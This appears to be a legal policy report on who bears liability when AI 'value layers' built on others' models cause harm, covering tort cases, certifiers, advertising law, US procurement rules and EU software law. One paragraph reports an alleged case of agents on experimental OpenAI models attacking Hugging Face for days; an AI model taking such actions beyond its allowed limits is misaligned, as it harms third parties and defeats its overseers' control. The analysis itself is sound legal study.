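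It's debatable how much AB 316 changed. Baker Botts, a law firm, writes that some developers had tried the defence. But Ramakrishnan searched for injury cases in which a developer had argued that a model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent, and found none. The developers had all claimed instead that they took reasonable precautions. Outside the United States, Air Canada tried a similar defence over a chatbot's wrong answer, and a Canadian tribunal rejected it in 2024, as Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) note in *Law at the Speed of AI*. They argue that when a kind of harm is foreseeable, an AI's unpredictability is part of the risk, not an excuse. If they are right, AB 316 mostly saves plaintiffs from having to argue a point they would have won anyway.

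Evidence about other people's fault can be worth a lot of money. Suppose the user sues for negligence in California, and the 200,000 consists of 150,000 for medical bills and lost earnings and 50,000 for pain and suffering. The jury assigns 60% of the fault to the violent partner, 20% to the vendor, and 10% each to the laboratory and the charity. Under another California statute, each firm is liable for all of the 150,000 but only for its own share of the 50,000.

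| | Bills and earnings | Pain and suffering |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Up to 150,000 | 10,000 |
| Laboratory | Up to 150,000 | 5,000 |
| Charity | Up to 150,000 | 5,000 |
| Partner, who has no money | 0 | 0 of the 30,000 owed |

The user collects at most 170,000. In Europe, the partner's violence would not have reduced the amount liable manufacturers owed, so the user could have collected the full 200,000.

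### The suits of 2026

Many of the US lawsuits filed in 2026 target OpenAI over its own products. Eight state attorneys general sued it on one day in mid-October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) also examines five complaints by private plaintiffs.

A July lawsuit involves the kind of advice that a value layer might give. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports a Florida pastor's allegation that ChatGPT gave him dangerous medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he put off seeing a doctor until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) alleges that he lost his career, his ministry and his home. Nobody had sold ChatGPT to him as a religious product, so OpenAI has no vendor to blame. If the same advice had come through a Christian layer on OpenAI's model, the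 parties would first have disputed whether OpenAI or the layer's vendor had introduced the spiritual guidance.

*Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, which an insurer filed in Illinois in March, takes a different approach. Epstein Becker Green's *Built to Blame* explains that the suit treats OpenAI as a provider of professional services, because someone used ChatGPT in place of a lawyer. If courts accept this, the component-parts rule may matter less, and they may ask whether a firm that offers counselling through a chatbot owes the same care as a counsellor.

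An earlier complaint dealt more directly with products that other firms build on a model. *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2024), from the campaign group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate OpenAI. The request covered customised versions of ChatGPT and other companies' products that use OpenAI's models through its API.

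*People v. OpenAI Foundation*, filed on 16 November, concerns a laboratory's own experiments. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California alleges that agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days in July. The state accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and creating a public nuisance. It dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and says the attack was entirely foreseeable, given how OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous. If a court agrees, plaintiffs elsewhere will find it easier to argue that a laboratory should have foreseen what its model did. But no vendor or deployer stood between OpenAI and the harm, so the case can't settle how to divide blame among a laboratory, a vendor and a deployer.

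The complaint names two OpenAI organisations and "Does 1-100", placeholders that California plaintiffs use for defendants they can't yet identify. The charity's user could likewise sue the charity, whose name is on the chat window, and use placeholders for the vendor and the laboratory until the charity's records identify them.

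## When a supplier vouches for values: seals, certificates and kosher labels

A charity that licenses a value layer "aligned" with its faith is partly paying for the vendor's assurance that somebody competent has checked how the product answers. Courts ruled on such assurances long before chatbots existed, in cases about a magazine, a safety inspector and a butcher's shop. Those rulings may help the charity's user, because a claim for careless vouching doesn't depend on whether software counts as a product.

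### The slippery shoes

The leading American case on seals of approval is the California Court of Appeal's *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp* (1969). The plaintiff, Hanberry, alleged that she bought a pair of shoes in March 1966, slipped on her vinyl kitchen floor while wearing them the same day, and was badly hurt. She sued the shop, the importer and Hearst, which published Good Housekeeping. Hearst had let the importer put the magazine's seal on the shoes and told readers, "We satisfy ourselves that products advertised in Good Housekeeping are good ones." Hanberry alleged that Hearst had tested the shoes carelessly or not at all.

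The trial judge dismissed her claims against Hearst, but the appeal court revived the one for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving someone false information. Hearst had lent its reputation to the sale for its own profit, so it owed buyers ordinary care in issuing the seal, even though it had no contract with them. Hearst argued that "good ones" was only an opinion. The court answered that a company posing as a disinterested expert can be liable for its opinions too. Hearst also pointed out that it had promised only a replacement or a refund, but the court held that this didn't limit its liability for an injury. Gloo's disclaimers probably wouldn't protect it from an injured outsider's claim either.

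The court refused to make Hearst strictly liable. At most Hearst had examined samples, so it could be held responsible for the shoes' general design and materials but not for a manufacturing defect in a single pair. Hanberry still had to prove her case at trial, where Hearst could argue that everyone knows new soles are slippery. In *Walters v. Seventeen Magazine* (1987), the same court declined to extend the rule to a magazine that had only carried an advertisement.

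The rule also requires a physical injury. In the California Court of Appeal's *Leining v. Foster Poultry Farms, Inc.* (2021), a shopper had paid extra for chicken with an "American Humane Certified" logo and alleged that the birds had lived no better than any others. Her claim against the certifier failed because she had lost only money. The judges cited an earlier case about a strict vegan who took a tuberculosis test after its distributors wrongly told him it contained no animal products. He couldn't use the rule either, because he had suffered only distress. Unlike the charity's user, who has medical bills, a believer who gets un-Christian advice from a "Christian" chatbot is in much the same position as the vegan.

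Another rule covers financial losses, but only for a limited group whom the certifier meant to guide. A logo on every packet of chicken in California is meant for everybody, so shoppers would not qualify. If a vendor wrote a safety assessment for one charity deciding whether to buy, the charity might qualify and recover its wasted fees.

The user may still have a claim against the vendor even if they had never heard of it or relied on its seal. The Hanberry court drew on a section of the Restatement under which a firm that carelessly gives false information can be liable when someone acts on it and endangers a third person, if the firm should have expected that. The charity acted on the vendor's assurance when it put the chat on its website, and the user is the third person.

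The outcome would then depend on what the vendor had checked. In the failure by design, a vendor that called its layer safe for families without testing it on any messages about violence would have a poor defence. In the failure to apply, a competent examination would have found that the layer let answers through unchecked during a server timeout. This is part of the general design, although the vendor would compare the timeout to one bad pair of shoes. In the failure by interaction, a court would ask whether the vendor had tested the layer on the model that the charity's users would get.

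### TÜV Rheinland and the breast implants

For riskier products, EU law requires an outside check by a "notified body", often a private company that the manufacturer hires. TÜV Rheinland, a German inspection company, did this check for PIP, a French maker of breast implants. PIP secretly filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen recount in *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach* that TÜV carried out eight assessments at the factory between 1998 and 2008. It announced every visit and never examined an implant.

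Elisabeth Schmitt had received PIP implants in 2008 and had them removed after the fraud came out. PIP was insolvent, so she sued TÜV for €40,000. Germany's highest civil court asked the EU's Court of Justice what the law had required of TÜV. In *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), the Court of Justice held that a notified body has no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read the manufacturer's business records. But once it has evidence that a device may break the rules, it must take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court agreed that the inspections exist to protect patients, but left it to national law to decide when a careless inspector must compensate them.

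National courts then reached opposite results about the same inspector. Schmitt lost in Germany in June 2017 because the court could not find that TÜV had known, or should have known, of the fraud before she received her implants. France's highest civil court examined the paperwork more closely. PIP had bought none of the approved gel in 2004, when it made about 20,000 implants, and TÜV's auditors acknowledged that they had checked the purchasing department. The Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023) called the mismatch between purchases and production an obvious anomaly that justified a surprise visit. A companion ruling, *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), also criticised auditors who had played down problems and grown steadily closer to the manufacturer. The judges accepted the patients' anxiety as a kind of damage.

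Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses* reported these rulings as the final confirmation of TÜV's liability. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) stressed that the judges had quashed parts of the lower judgments and returned the dispute to an appeal court in Lyon, and that the criminal courts had recognised TÜV as a victim of the fraud. The two accounts are compatible. In the first ruling, for example, the judges upheld the finding that TÜV had fallen short, but the lower court had contradicted itself about when the consequences began. Three months before these rulings, an appeal court had awarded 13 women an average of €16,555 each, according to their lawyers in Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023).

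No EU law requires a charity to hire an inspector for its chatbot's values, so a firm that offers such a certificate has no statutory duties like TÜV's. A national court could still apply the same reasoning. Reviewing the vendor's written principles once a year, without reading any conversations, might be adequate until the charity forwards a transcript in which the chatbot tells a bruised user to be patient. The certifier would then have to examine the chatbot's answers or withdraw the certificate. A vendor that certifies its own layer receives such complaints directly and has an obvious motive to play them down.

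### Who decides what is kosher

A laboratory can't test whether advice is Christian the way it can test whether silicone is industrial or medical grade. American courts can't decide the question either, because the First Amendment bars them from settling questions of religious doctrine. A judge who did so would be giving one group's beliefs the force of law.

Brian and Jeffrey Yarmeisch sold kosher meat at a butcher's shop in Commack, Long Island, under the supervision of a rabbi from the Conservative branch of Judaism. New York State defined kosher food as food "prepared in accordance with the orthodox Hebrew religious requirements". Its inspectors took away meat labelled "soaked and salted", and the laboratory found too little salt on the surface. The brothers paid penalties of $600 and $300. In 1988 the state quarantined lamb tongues that the shop's rabbi had certified, because they were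 sitting in salt water, which it said made them irreversibly non-kosher.

The brothers sued, and in *Commack Self-Service Kosher Meats, Inc. v. Weiss* (2002), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, struck down the definition and the rules that depended on it. Officials couldn't enforce those rules without applying religious law, and the state had sided with one branch of Judaism against others. Colb (2002), in *Why Kosher Fraud Statutes Aren’t Kosher*, thought the court was right but reported that a number of Orthodox groups were upset because they considered the statutes essential protection against fraud.

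New York kept some of that protection with a 2004 law that lets sellers follow any kosher standard but requires them to disclose who certified the food. A shop that prepares food on the premises posts a form stating how often the certifier visits, whether the meat is soaked and salted, and, if it also sells non-kosher food, whether it keeps separate utensils. Inspectors check that these statements are true and leave the religious question to the customer. The Yarmeisches sued over this law too, and lost in the Second Circuit's *Commack Self-Service Kosher Meats, Inc. v. Hooker* (2012). The court noted that Jewish customers reportedly made up less than 30% of kosher buyers, which helped show that the state had an ordinary consumer-protection purpose.

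In 2022 the Supreme Court abandoned the test for laws about religion that both decisions used, but the rule against courts deciding religious doctrine is much older and doesn't depend on that test. A charity therefore can't win an American lawsuit by arguing that its vendor's layer isn't really Christian, though it could win by proving that the vendor claimed approval from a panel of pastors that never met.

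### Promises a court can test

New York's form replaces one religious word with several facts that anyone can check. This makes it a good model for the contract when a charity buys a value layer.

| Promise | Can a US court test it? |
|---|---|
| "Truly Christian" | No. The judge would have to choose between churches. |
| "Ethical" | Not unless the contract defines it. A court would probably treat it as vague praise. |
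| "Faithful to the Catechism" | Only in part. A judge can read the text but can't settle a dispute about its meaning. |
| "Quotes the Catechism accurately and cites the paragraph" | Yes, by comparing the words. |
| "These five pastors approved version 4 of the principles" | Yes, from the records or by asking them. |
| "Follows this published text", where the text gives plain instructions | Yes, by comparing the answers with the instructions. |
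| "Refers any mention of violence to a helpline" | Yes, by reading the conversations. |

A testable promise can still be the wrong one, since in the failure by design the vendor follows its published text perfectly. Only the helpline promise is broken in all three versions of the family-advice example. But the vendor might argue that "gets rough after drinking" isn't a mention of violence, so the contract should give examples of what counts. Besides promising never to advise staying and to block answers when the filter is down, the vendor could commit to testing the service on 300 agreed messages after every change to the model or the principles, and to sending the charity the results.

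If the service passes 299 independent tests without a failure, the vendor can say with 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than 1 in 100 messages reporting violence. This assumes that the test messages resemble real ones, but frightened people often write less clearly than testers. If a thousand users reported violence in a year, a 1% failure rate would mean about ten dangerous answers. The charity will therefore want the contract to cover any dangerous answer, while the vendor will want it to specify a failure rate.

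If the parties care about doctrine, their contract can name someone, such as a board of theologians, to decide whether an answer fits the tradition. American courts generally enforce the awards of religious arbitrators without reviewing their theology. NurAI's supervisory board of scholars could fill that role.

### Gloo's Flourishing AI benchmark

Gloo has tried to measure values directly. Its Flourishing AI benchmark, a standard test for comparing models, has a general version and a Christian one, which Gloo developed with the Bible publisher Biblica and a panel that included theologians, pastors and psychologists. Both versions use the same 807 questions about character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith, according to Gloo's *Flourishing AI Insights Report*.

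Some questions are multiple choice. Another language model marks the written answers from 0 to 100 while playing an expert, secular in the general version and Christian in the other. It also marks how well an answer about one area, such as money, supports the other six. Gloo combines the scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies n scores and takes the nth root, so one weak score lowers the result more than it would lower an ordinary average. Scores of 90, 90 and 10 have an ordinary average of 63 but a geometric mean of 43.

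In December 2025 Gloo published results for 20 models from other companies. These are some of them:

| Model | General score | Christian score |
|---|---|---|
| xAI Grok 4 | 85 | 63 |
| OpenAI GPT-5 | 84 | 67 |
| Qwen3 235B | 83 | 70 |
| Google Gemini 3 | 81 | 60 |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.5 | 79 | 60 |
| Meta Llama 3.1 8B | 51 | 41 |

(Axios reported that Claude did best on the Christian version, but Qwen3 scored highest in Gloo's own table.) The gap was widest on faith, where the leading closed models scored between 43 and 59. The models Gloo had tuned itself scored between 72 and 85, averaging 79.

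Gloo chose the questions, wrote the marking criteria, set up the judges and trained the models that scored highest. The scores may still be accurate, but a model trained towards Gloo's idea of a good answer should do well when Gloo marks it. Gloo observes that most models avoid theological claims "unless explicitly prompted otherwise", so a fairer comparison would be with the same model, untuned but given a one-line request for a Christian answer. If that line closed most of the gap, a buyer would have little reason to pay for the tuning. Gloo also illustrates the benefit of tuning by comparing its version of DeepSeek-R1 with a different model, DeepSeek-v3.2, although an untuned R1 scored five points higher than v3.2 on the Christian test.

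In the report, Gloo states that its models beat the others by more than 30 points on average on the Christian benchmark. That sentence would worry an advertising lawyer, because the comparison beside it covers only faith. The 20 outside models averaged about 61 overall and 48 on faith. If a model with those scores matched Gloo's 79 on faith and changed nothing else, its overall score would rise only to about 66.

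A high score is also weak evidence of safety. One thorough answer about treatments for foot pain got 21 out of 100, partly because it cited no sources. Gloo lists putting self-actualisation above self-sacrifice as one way models mishandle Christian ethics. That may be sound theology, but a judge applying this standard could reward a reply that tells a bruised user to be patient. Gloo does say that the benchmark accepts safety-oriented guidance. A charity would still need separate results for users in danger, and these would need to cover whole conversations because the benchmark tests only single replies.

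A vendor's own test can prove that, on a certain date, its product gave more of the answers preferred by the judge the vendor chose. That is useful to a buyer who shares the vendor's outlook. A court can check whether the vendor reported the scores honestly, but it can't check whether a test is based on "an authentic biblical worldview", as Gloo's Skytland described one in CBN's *Does Artificial Intelligence Reject a Biblical Worldview?*.

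### Advertising law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the main US law against deceptive business practices. A firm that makes a factual claim about its product must already have a reasonable basis for it. Several FTC cases over AI products ended in final orders in 2025, and the claims at issue resemble those a value-layer vendor might make.

- **Meeting a published standard.** accessiBe sold an AI plug-in that it said could make any website comply with the published accessibility guidelines for disabled users. The FTC alleged that it couldn't, and accessiBe paid $1 million.
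- **A test score.** Workado advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. Independent testing put it at 53% on general writing, according to the FTC, because the underlying model had been built for academic work.
- **Matching a professional.** DoNotPay called its chatbot a robot lawyer without testing whether it performed like one. It paid $193,000.
- **Freedom from bias.** IntelliVision claimed that its face-recognition software had no racial or gender bias, and the FTC alleged that it lacked the evidence.

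The last is the closest to a claim about values. For face recognition, "unbiased" means similar error rates for different groups, which anyone with enough photographs can measure, though the word can sound like moral praise. A vendor that calls its layer "values-aligned" may likewise be making a factual claim, depending on what customers take the words to mean. *"free-run" chicken was plausibly misleading, but "wild-caught fish" claims needed more* (2021) describes a pet-food case in which a federal judge let a buyer argue that reasonable shoppers expect "free-run" chickens to have had better lives than usual. By contrast, the California Court of Appeal noted in the chicken case that the American food-labelling agency has declined to fix one meaning for animal-welfare claims because they "mean different things to different people". The agency asks producers to explain the claim or name the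 certifier, much as New York does for kosher food.

The FTC would have trouble acting against the word "Christian" on its own. It would have a better case if the vendor implied that the layer improves a model's answers or protects users. To support such a claim, a vendor would need to publish the values it means and compare the same model with and without the layer. People from the tradition concerned should mark the answers without knowing which version produced them. The questions should include the dangerous ones that customers will ask, and the vendor should repeat the test when the model changes. The vendor should also disclose that it ran the test itself. In 2017 the FTC acted against the paint maker Benjamin Moore for using a "Green Promise" seal without making clear that the company had awarded it to itself.

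The FTC has become more cautious about holding vendors responsible for what customers do with a product. In December 2025 it set aside its order against Rytr, which it had accused of selling a writing tool that could produce fake reviews. The agency is therefore more likely to pursue a vendor over claims on its own sales page than over a charity's misuse of the layer.

The FTC probably can't act against the charity, since it has little power over genuine non-profits. The injured user can't sue under the federal law either, because only the FTC can enforce it. State consumer laws allow private lawsuits, but many, including California's unfair competition law, are designed to return money a customer lost. The user paid nothing for the chat, so the claim for the 200,000 would still have to be based on the injury.

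## US government contracts that specify an AI system's values

The charity in the family-advice example accepts the vendor's choice of values and the vendor's terms. A federal agency has far more bargaining power. Since 2025, US agencies have been under orders to specify the values they want in their contracts for large language models, along with a penalty for vendors that fail to deliver them.

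### Two principles and an exception

President Trump signed the order on 23 July 2025. The text, which the Federal Register published as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), opens with complaints about particular models, including one that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings in its pictures. Trump wrote that the government should hesitate to regulate models that private customers buy, but has an obligation not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. Agencies may therefore buy only language models that developers have built according to two "Unbiased AI Principles":

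- **Truth-seeking.** The model answers factual questions truthfully, gives priority to accuracy and objectivity, and admits uncertainty when the evidence is incomplete or conflicting.
- **Ideological neutrality.** The model is a nonpartisan tool that doesn't slant its answers toward "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

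The last exception leaves room for value layers. Vendors can comply with the second principle by being open about their judgments, for example by disclosing the system prompt. On that reading, an office of military chaplains could buy a Catholic layer if its users could see whose principles shaped the answers. (The constitutional limits on government support for religion would be a separate problem.)

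### What vendors must disclose

In December 2025, the White House budget office issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), which instructed agencies to ask every vendor of a language model for an acceptable use policy, a summary of how the model or system was built and tested, guides for users, and a way to report answers that violate the principles.

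An agency that wants more assurance can ask for system prompts, bias test results, and details of any changes the vendor made to satisfy a foreign regulator. It can also ask a vendor that didn't develop the model to disclose the classifiers, prompts, fine-tuning and filters it has added, which together could fairly be called a value layer.

These further disclosures are optional, though, and Vought acknowledged that a reseller may have little information to provide. When an agency buys through a reseller, how much it learns depends on whether the model's developer will cooperate. Hickok (2026), in Lawfare, criticised the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Agencies have to amend existing contracts only where practicable, and at the latest before extending them. The memorandum doesn't bind agencies when they buy national security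 systems, and it expires in December 2027 unless the budget office renews it.

### What failure costs

Trump also ordered agencies to require in each new contract that the vendor pay decommissioning costs if the agency ends the contract because the vendor broke it and didn't fix the problem within a reasonable time. The order doesn't define these costs, but they would presumably include removing the model, exporting the agency's data and reconnecting its other software.

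Vought left decommissioning costs out of the memorandum. Instead, he told agencies to label the relevant requirements "material" to eligibility and payment, so that they can terminate a contract for default if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. That label could cost a vendor more than decommissioning would, because under the False Claims Act a contractor that knowingly or recklessly makes a false statement material to payment can owe three times the government's loss. This liability would mainly threaten a vendor that certified its layer as neutral while its hidden instructions favoured a party, rather than one that tried to be neutral and fell short.

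### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that agencies across the government use, turned the principles into contract language during 2026, publishing two drafts before the final text. It issued the first, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), in March. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) compares that draft with the June version, and FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the final text.

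| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty on values | Make commercial efforts to ensure the system follows both principles | Ensure that it does | Make reasonable efforts toward accuracy and objectivity on factual questions |
| Firms behind the contractor | Contractor responsible for all of them | Separate duties for four roles, from developer to service provider | Contractor responsible for implementing the clause, with best efforts to vet subcontractors |
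| Government's own tests | At any time, with no duty to disclose the method | Method disclosed only if the government penalises the contractor over bias | Automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content" |
| Decommissioning costs | Contractor pays reasonable costs | Capped at a percentage the contracting officer sets | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

GSA's March draft was stricter than the executive order in one respect. It copied the ban on building in ideological judgments but left out the exception for judgments the user can see, so even a fully disclosed religious layer would have violated the ban. The final clause omits both the ban and the list of principles, although contractors must still explain on request how they test for those principles.

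The clause took effect on 19 October 2026 as a "class deviation", a change to purchasing rules that GSA can make before formal rulemaking. The law firm Wiley reported in its alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that GSA planned to add the clause to its largest family of standing contracts on 6 November. Late that month, Zava (2026) wrote in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* that the formal rulemaking was still to come.

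### A model provider that never signed

In March, GSA proposed making the contractor responsible for any "Service Provider", meaning any firm that directly or indirectly supplied, operated or licensed the AI but was not a party to the contract. A vendor whose product was built on OpenAI's model would have been responsible to the government for OpenAI, including for bias in training data that the vendor could not inspect.

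The industry objected strongly. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause* (2026) argued that firms building on other companies' models can't guarantee that those models are neutral. BSA, a software trade association, said contractors have no way to impose requirements on a developer further up the supply chain. Pullin and colleagues pointed out that the June draft still left contractors responsible for providers that might not know they were supporting a federal contract.

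Under the final clause, the contractor must "flow down" the terms, meaning copy them into its own contracts, to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy or run the model. But a firm counts as a subcontractor only if it handles government data. That gives different results for the firms in a value chain:

- A laboratory that hosts the model receives every prompt, so it probably counts. The contractor has to persuade it to accept the terms or find another laboratory.
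- A laboratory that publishes a model for download never touches the agency's data, so the contractor has nobody to pass the terms to.
- A value-layer vendor that runs a server counts, but one that emails a document of principles doesn't.

Nvidia had asked for roughly this. Its external affairs chief wrote, in a comment that Will quotes, that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." That rule is sensible for protecting confidential data but poor for values, because the people who train a model or write its principles can shape every answer without handling any of the customer's data.

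The contractor answers to the government for a model provider that did not sign the contract, but mostly for how carefully it chose and supervised that provider. It can show this care with signed statements from subcontractors and a record of its checks. If the model is biased anyway, the contractor can argue that it made reasonable efforts, but the government can still suspend use. The contractor's claim against the provider is limited to what the provider promised in its own terms.

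### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The buyer's values can also conflict with the model provider's. Anthropic sought assurances that the US military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused any such restrictions (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). The Pentagon reportedly demanded to be able to use the models for "all lawful purposes" (Burr & Forman, *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*). The administration then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, GSA removed the company from its programmes, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk.

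The demand that an AI system be available for all lawful purposes implies that Congress, the courts and the chain of command should set the limits on military force, and that a software company shouldn't add its own. The demand also has a practical reason, since a commander can't plan operations around a tool whose maker may have trained it to refuse. But sellers routinely set conditions on their products, and a buyer that dislikes them can go to a competitor. A supply-chain designation is much more severe than switching to a competitor, because it can also keep the seller's product out of other contractors' work.

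On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. In August a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority in the Washington case accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* reports that the court read the supply-chain security statute broadly, and that contractors may now hesitate to air disputes with the department in public. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

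The majority's reasoning is awkward for every laboratory that hosts its own model. Continuing control over the model is a reason to hold the laboratory liable in an injury suit, and the Pentagon treated the same control as a reason not to buy. A laboratory could satisfy the Pentagon by handing over a copy that the laboratory can't alter, but then it couldn't repair the copy.

Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) observed that the same conflict arose in GSA's March draft. GSA wanted a licence for "any lawful Government purpose" and a promise that the system would not refuse a request because of the contractor's or the model provider's "discretionary policies". A reseller of Claude would have had to make a promise on Anthropic's behalf that Anthropic had just declined to make itself. In June, GSA dropped both terms and asked only to use the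 product's commercially available features for the purposes of the contract. The final clause still overrides any conflicting terms of service, so a laboratory's usage policy applies only where it is compatible with the clause.

### The European Commission's clauses

Public buyers in Europe can use the European Commission's *Procurement of High-Risk AI* clauses, which have no rule on political neutrality. The clauses make the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems part of the supplier's contract. The supplier must manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, help the public body explain individual decisions to the people affected, and cooperate with audits. The parties use an annex to record the accuracy they expect. A lighter version covers systems outside the high-risk list and would suit a city buying something like the charity's chat service.

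The European clauses can still apply to a value layer that does harm. If a state school bought the admissions tool that marks down children of separated parents, it could treat the result as a risk to fundamental rights that the supplier should have found and reduced, without having to show that a preference for intact families is an ideology. But the clauses are voluntary, and they leave payment and general liability to the main contract. A school that copies them without negotiating liability would have terms that describe the supplier's failure in detail but no agreed remedy for it.

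### Who defines, measures and pays

| | Terms like Gloo's | GSA's clause | The Commission's clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who defines failure | The vendor, which promises little about content | The government, in broad words | Both parties, following the AI Act |
| Who measures it | Nobody the customer can rely on, since the customer may not monitor performance | The government, with its own tests | The supplier, subject to audit |
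| Who pays | The customer, beyond about three months' fees | The contractor, up to 25% of the order for decommissioning | Whoever the main contract names |

Suppose a federal agency for military families places a $400,000 order for the chat service in the family-advice example. The agency finds a violation in testing, and the vendor fails to fix it. The agency then terminates the contract and spends $150,000 on decommissioning. The vendor owes $100,000 of that, and the agency bears the other $50,000. None of the money goes to the injured user, and the executive order creates no rights for outsiders.

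The government's specification might also protect the vendor from liability to the user. *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) concerned a Marine who drowned when his helicopter crashed, allegedly because the escape hatch opened outward and water pressure held it shut. The Supreme Court held that a military contractor isn't liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of dangers that it knew about and the government didn't. Courts disagree about how far this extends beyond military equipment. "Objectivity" is far too vague to be a precise specification. But if agency officials had read the vendor's principles, heard a warning about violence and approved the text anyway, the vendor could at least try this defence in the failure by design.

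GSA's clause fits the three failures unevenly. In the failure by design, a tester might classify advice to save the marriage as unsolicited ideological content, but the contractor's own duty concerns factual questions, and the user asked for advice. In the failure to apply, the contractor must report within seven days any material change that weakens safety guardrails, but it would argue that a timeout isn't a change. Government testing could help most with the failure by interaction. In the March draft, GSA reserved the right to test the system as deployed and configured for its users, which would test the model and the layer together, but the test would need to include questions about bruises as well as politics.

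Zava recommends that private buyers copy the part of the clause that combines notice of a model change with early access to the new model and tests the buyer runs itself. In March GSA had asked for 30 days' access to a major new version and 15 days' access to a minor one before the vendor withdrew the old model. A charity could test a new model on its dozen messages from frightened users in an afternoon, so even 15 days would be enough, if a vendor would agree to it.

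### Can a contract specify neutrality?

Part of the case for specifying an AI system's values in government contracts is that the government is a customer. An agency that answers the public through a chatbot has good reason to care whether the chatbot favours a party, and some kinds of favouritism are measurable. Vought's memorandum mentions tests with pairs of prompts on political topics. A tester might ask for 100 speeches in favour of tax cuts and 100 in favour of tax rises, then count the refusals. If the model refuses 3 of the first and 20 of the second, the agency can show the vendor those results. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, finds it hard to object to testing for bias in itself.

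She objects to the wording around it, saying in Will (2026), *‘Hallelujah’*, that "ideological content could mean very different things to different people". The US food-labelling agency reached a similar conclusion about animal-welfare claims. She worries that officials could label a view ideological and then refuse to deal with the firm. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, greeted the removal of most references to the principles with "Hallelujah", and called the underlying requirement technically and contractually unworkable. According to Will (2026), *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, Palantir, which sells software to the military, had wanted GSA to withdraw the rule, and Microsoft and Nvidia also objected to the June draft.

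The critics have the stronger argument. Paired prompts measure whether a model treats two sides alike, and sometimes it shouldn't. When one party to a factual dispute is wrong, a model that gives both answers equal weight passes the neutrality test but fails the truthfulness test. Someone also has to decide which beliefs count as ideology before anyone can test for them. Trump's order lists unconscious bias and systemic racism, and another president could list family-first counselling without changing GSA's clause.

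Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another digital rights group, told Will that the pared-back wording leaves less opportunity for political abuse, but that an official could still use it to pressure a vendor. The vendor would have little recourse, because the final clause lets the government suspend a model at any time and omits the June draft's wording that tied suspension to unresolved performance problems.

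## Software supply-chain law: the Cyber Resilience Act and the CrowdStrike outage

Software companies have built products with other firms' code for decades, so the law on software security already deals with faults in third-party components. The most detailed rules are in the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (CRA, 2024), which covers hardware and software supplied in the EU that can connect to a device or network. The CRA concerns security flaws rather than bad advice, but a vendor that builds on an AI laboratory's model is in much the same position as a manufacturer that builds on someone else's code.

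### What a manufacturer owes for someone else's part

Under the CRA, the firm that markets a product under its own name must deal with security flaws anywhere in it, including in parts it bought or downloaded. It has four main duties:

1. Before building in a component, it must check it with due diligence. Depending on the risk, it might look for a CE mark (the maker's declaration that a product meets EU rules), review the component's history of security updates, search public databases for known flaws or run extra tests.
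2. It must keep a "software bill of materials", a machine-readable list of components that covers at least those the product relies on directly. It doesn't have to publish the list, but the authorities can ask for it.
3. When it finds a flaw in a component, it must tell whoever makes or maintains the component, fix the problem in its own product and share any fix it has written.
4. It must go on handling flaws for a support period of at least five years, unless people will use the product for less time than that.

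The value of a component list became obvious in December 2021, when news broke of a serious security flaw in Log4j, a free component that records what a program does. Thousands of products contained Log4j, and many companies spent weeks finding out whether theirs did.

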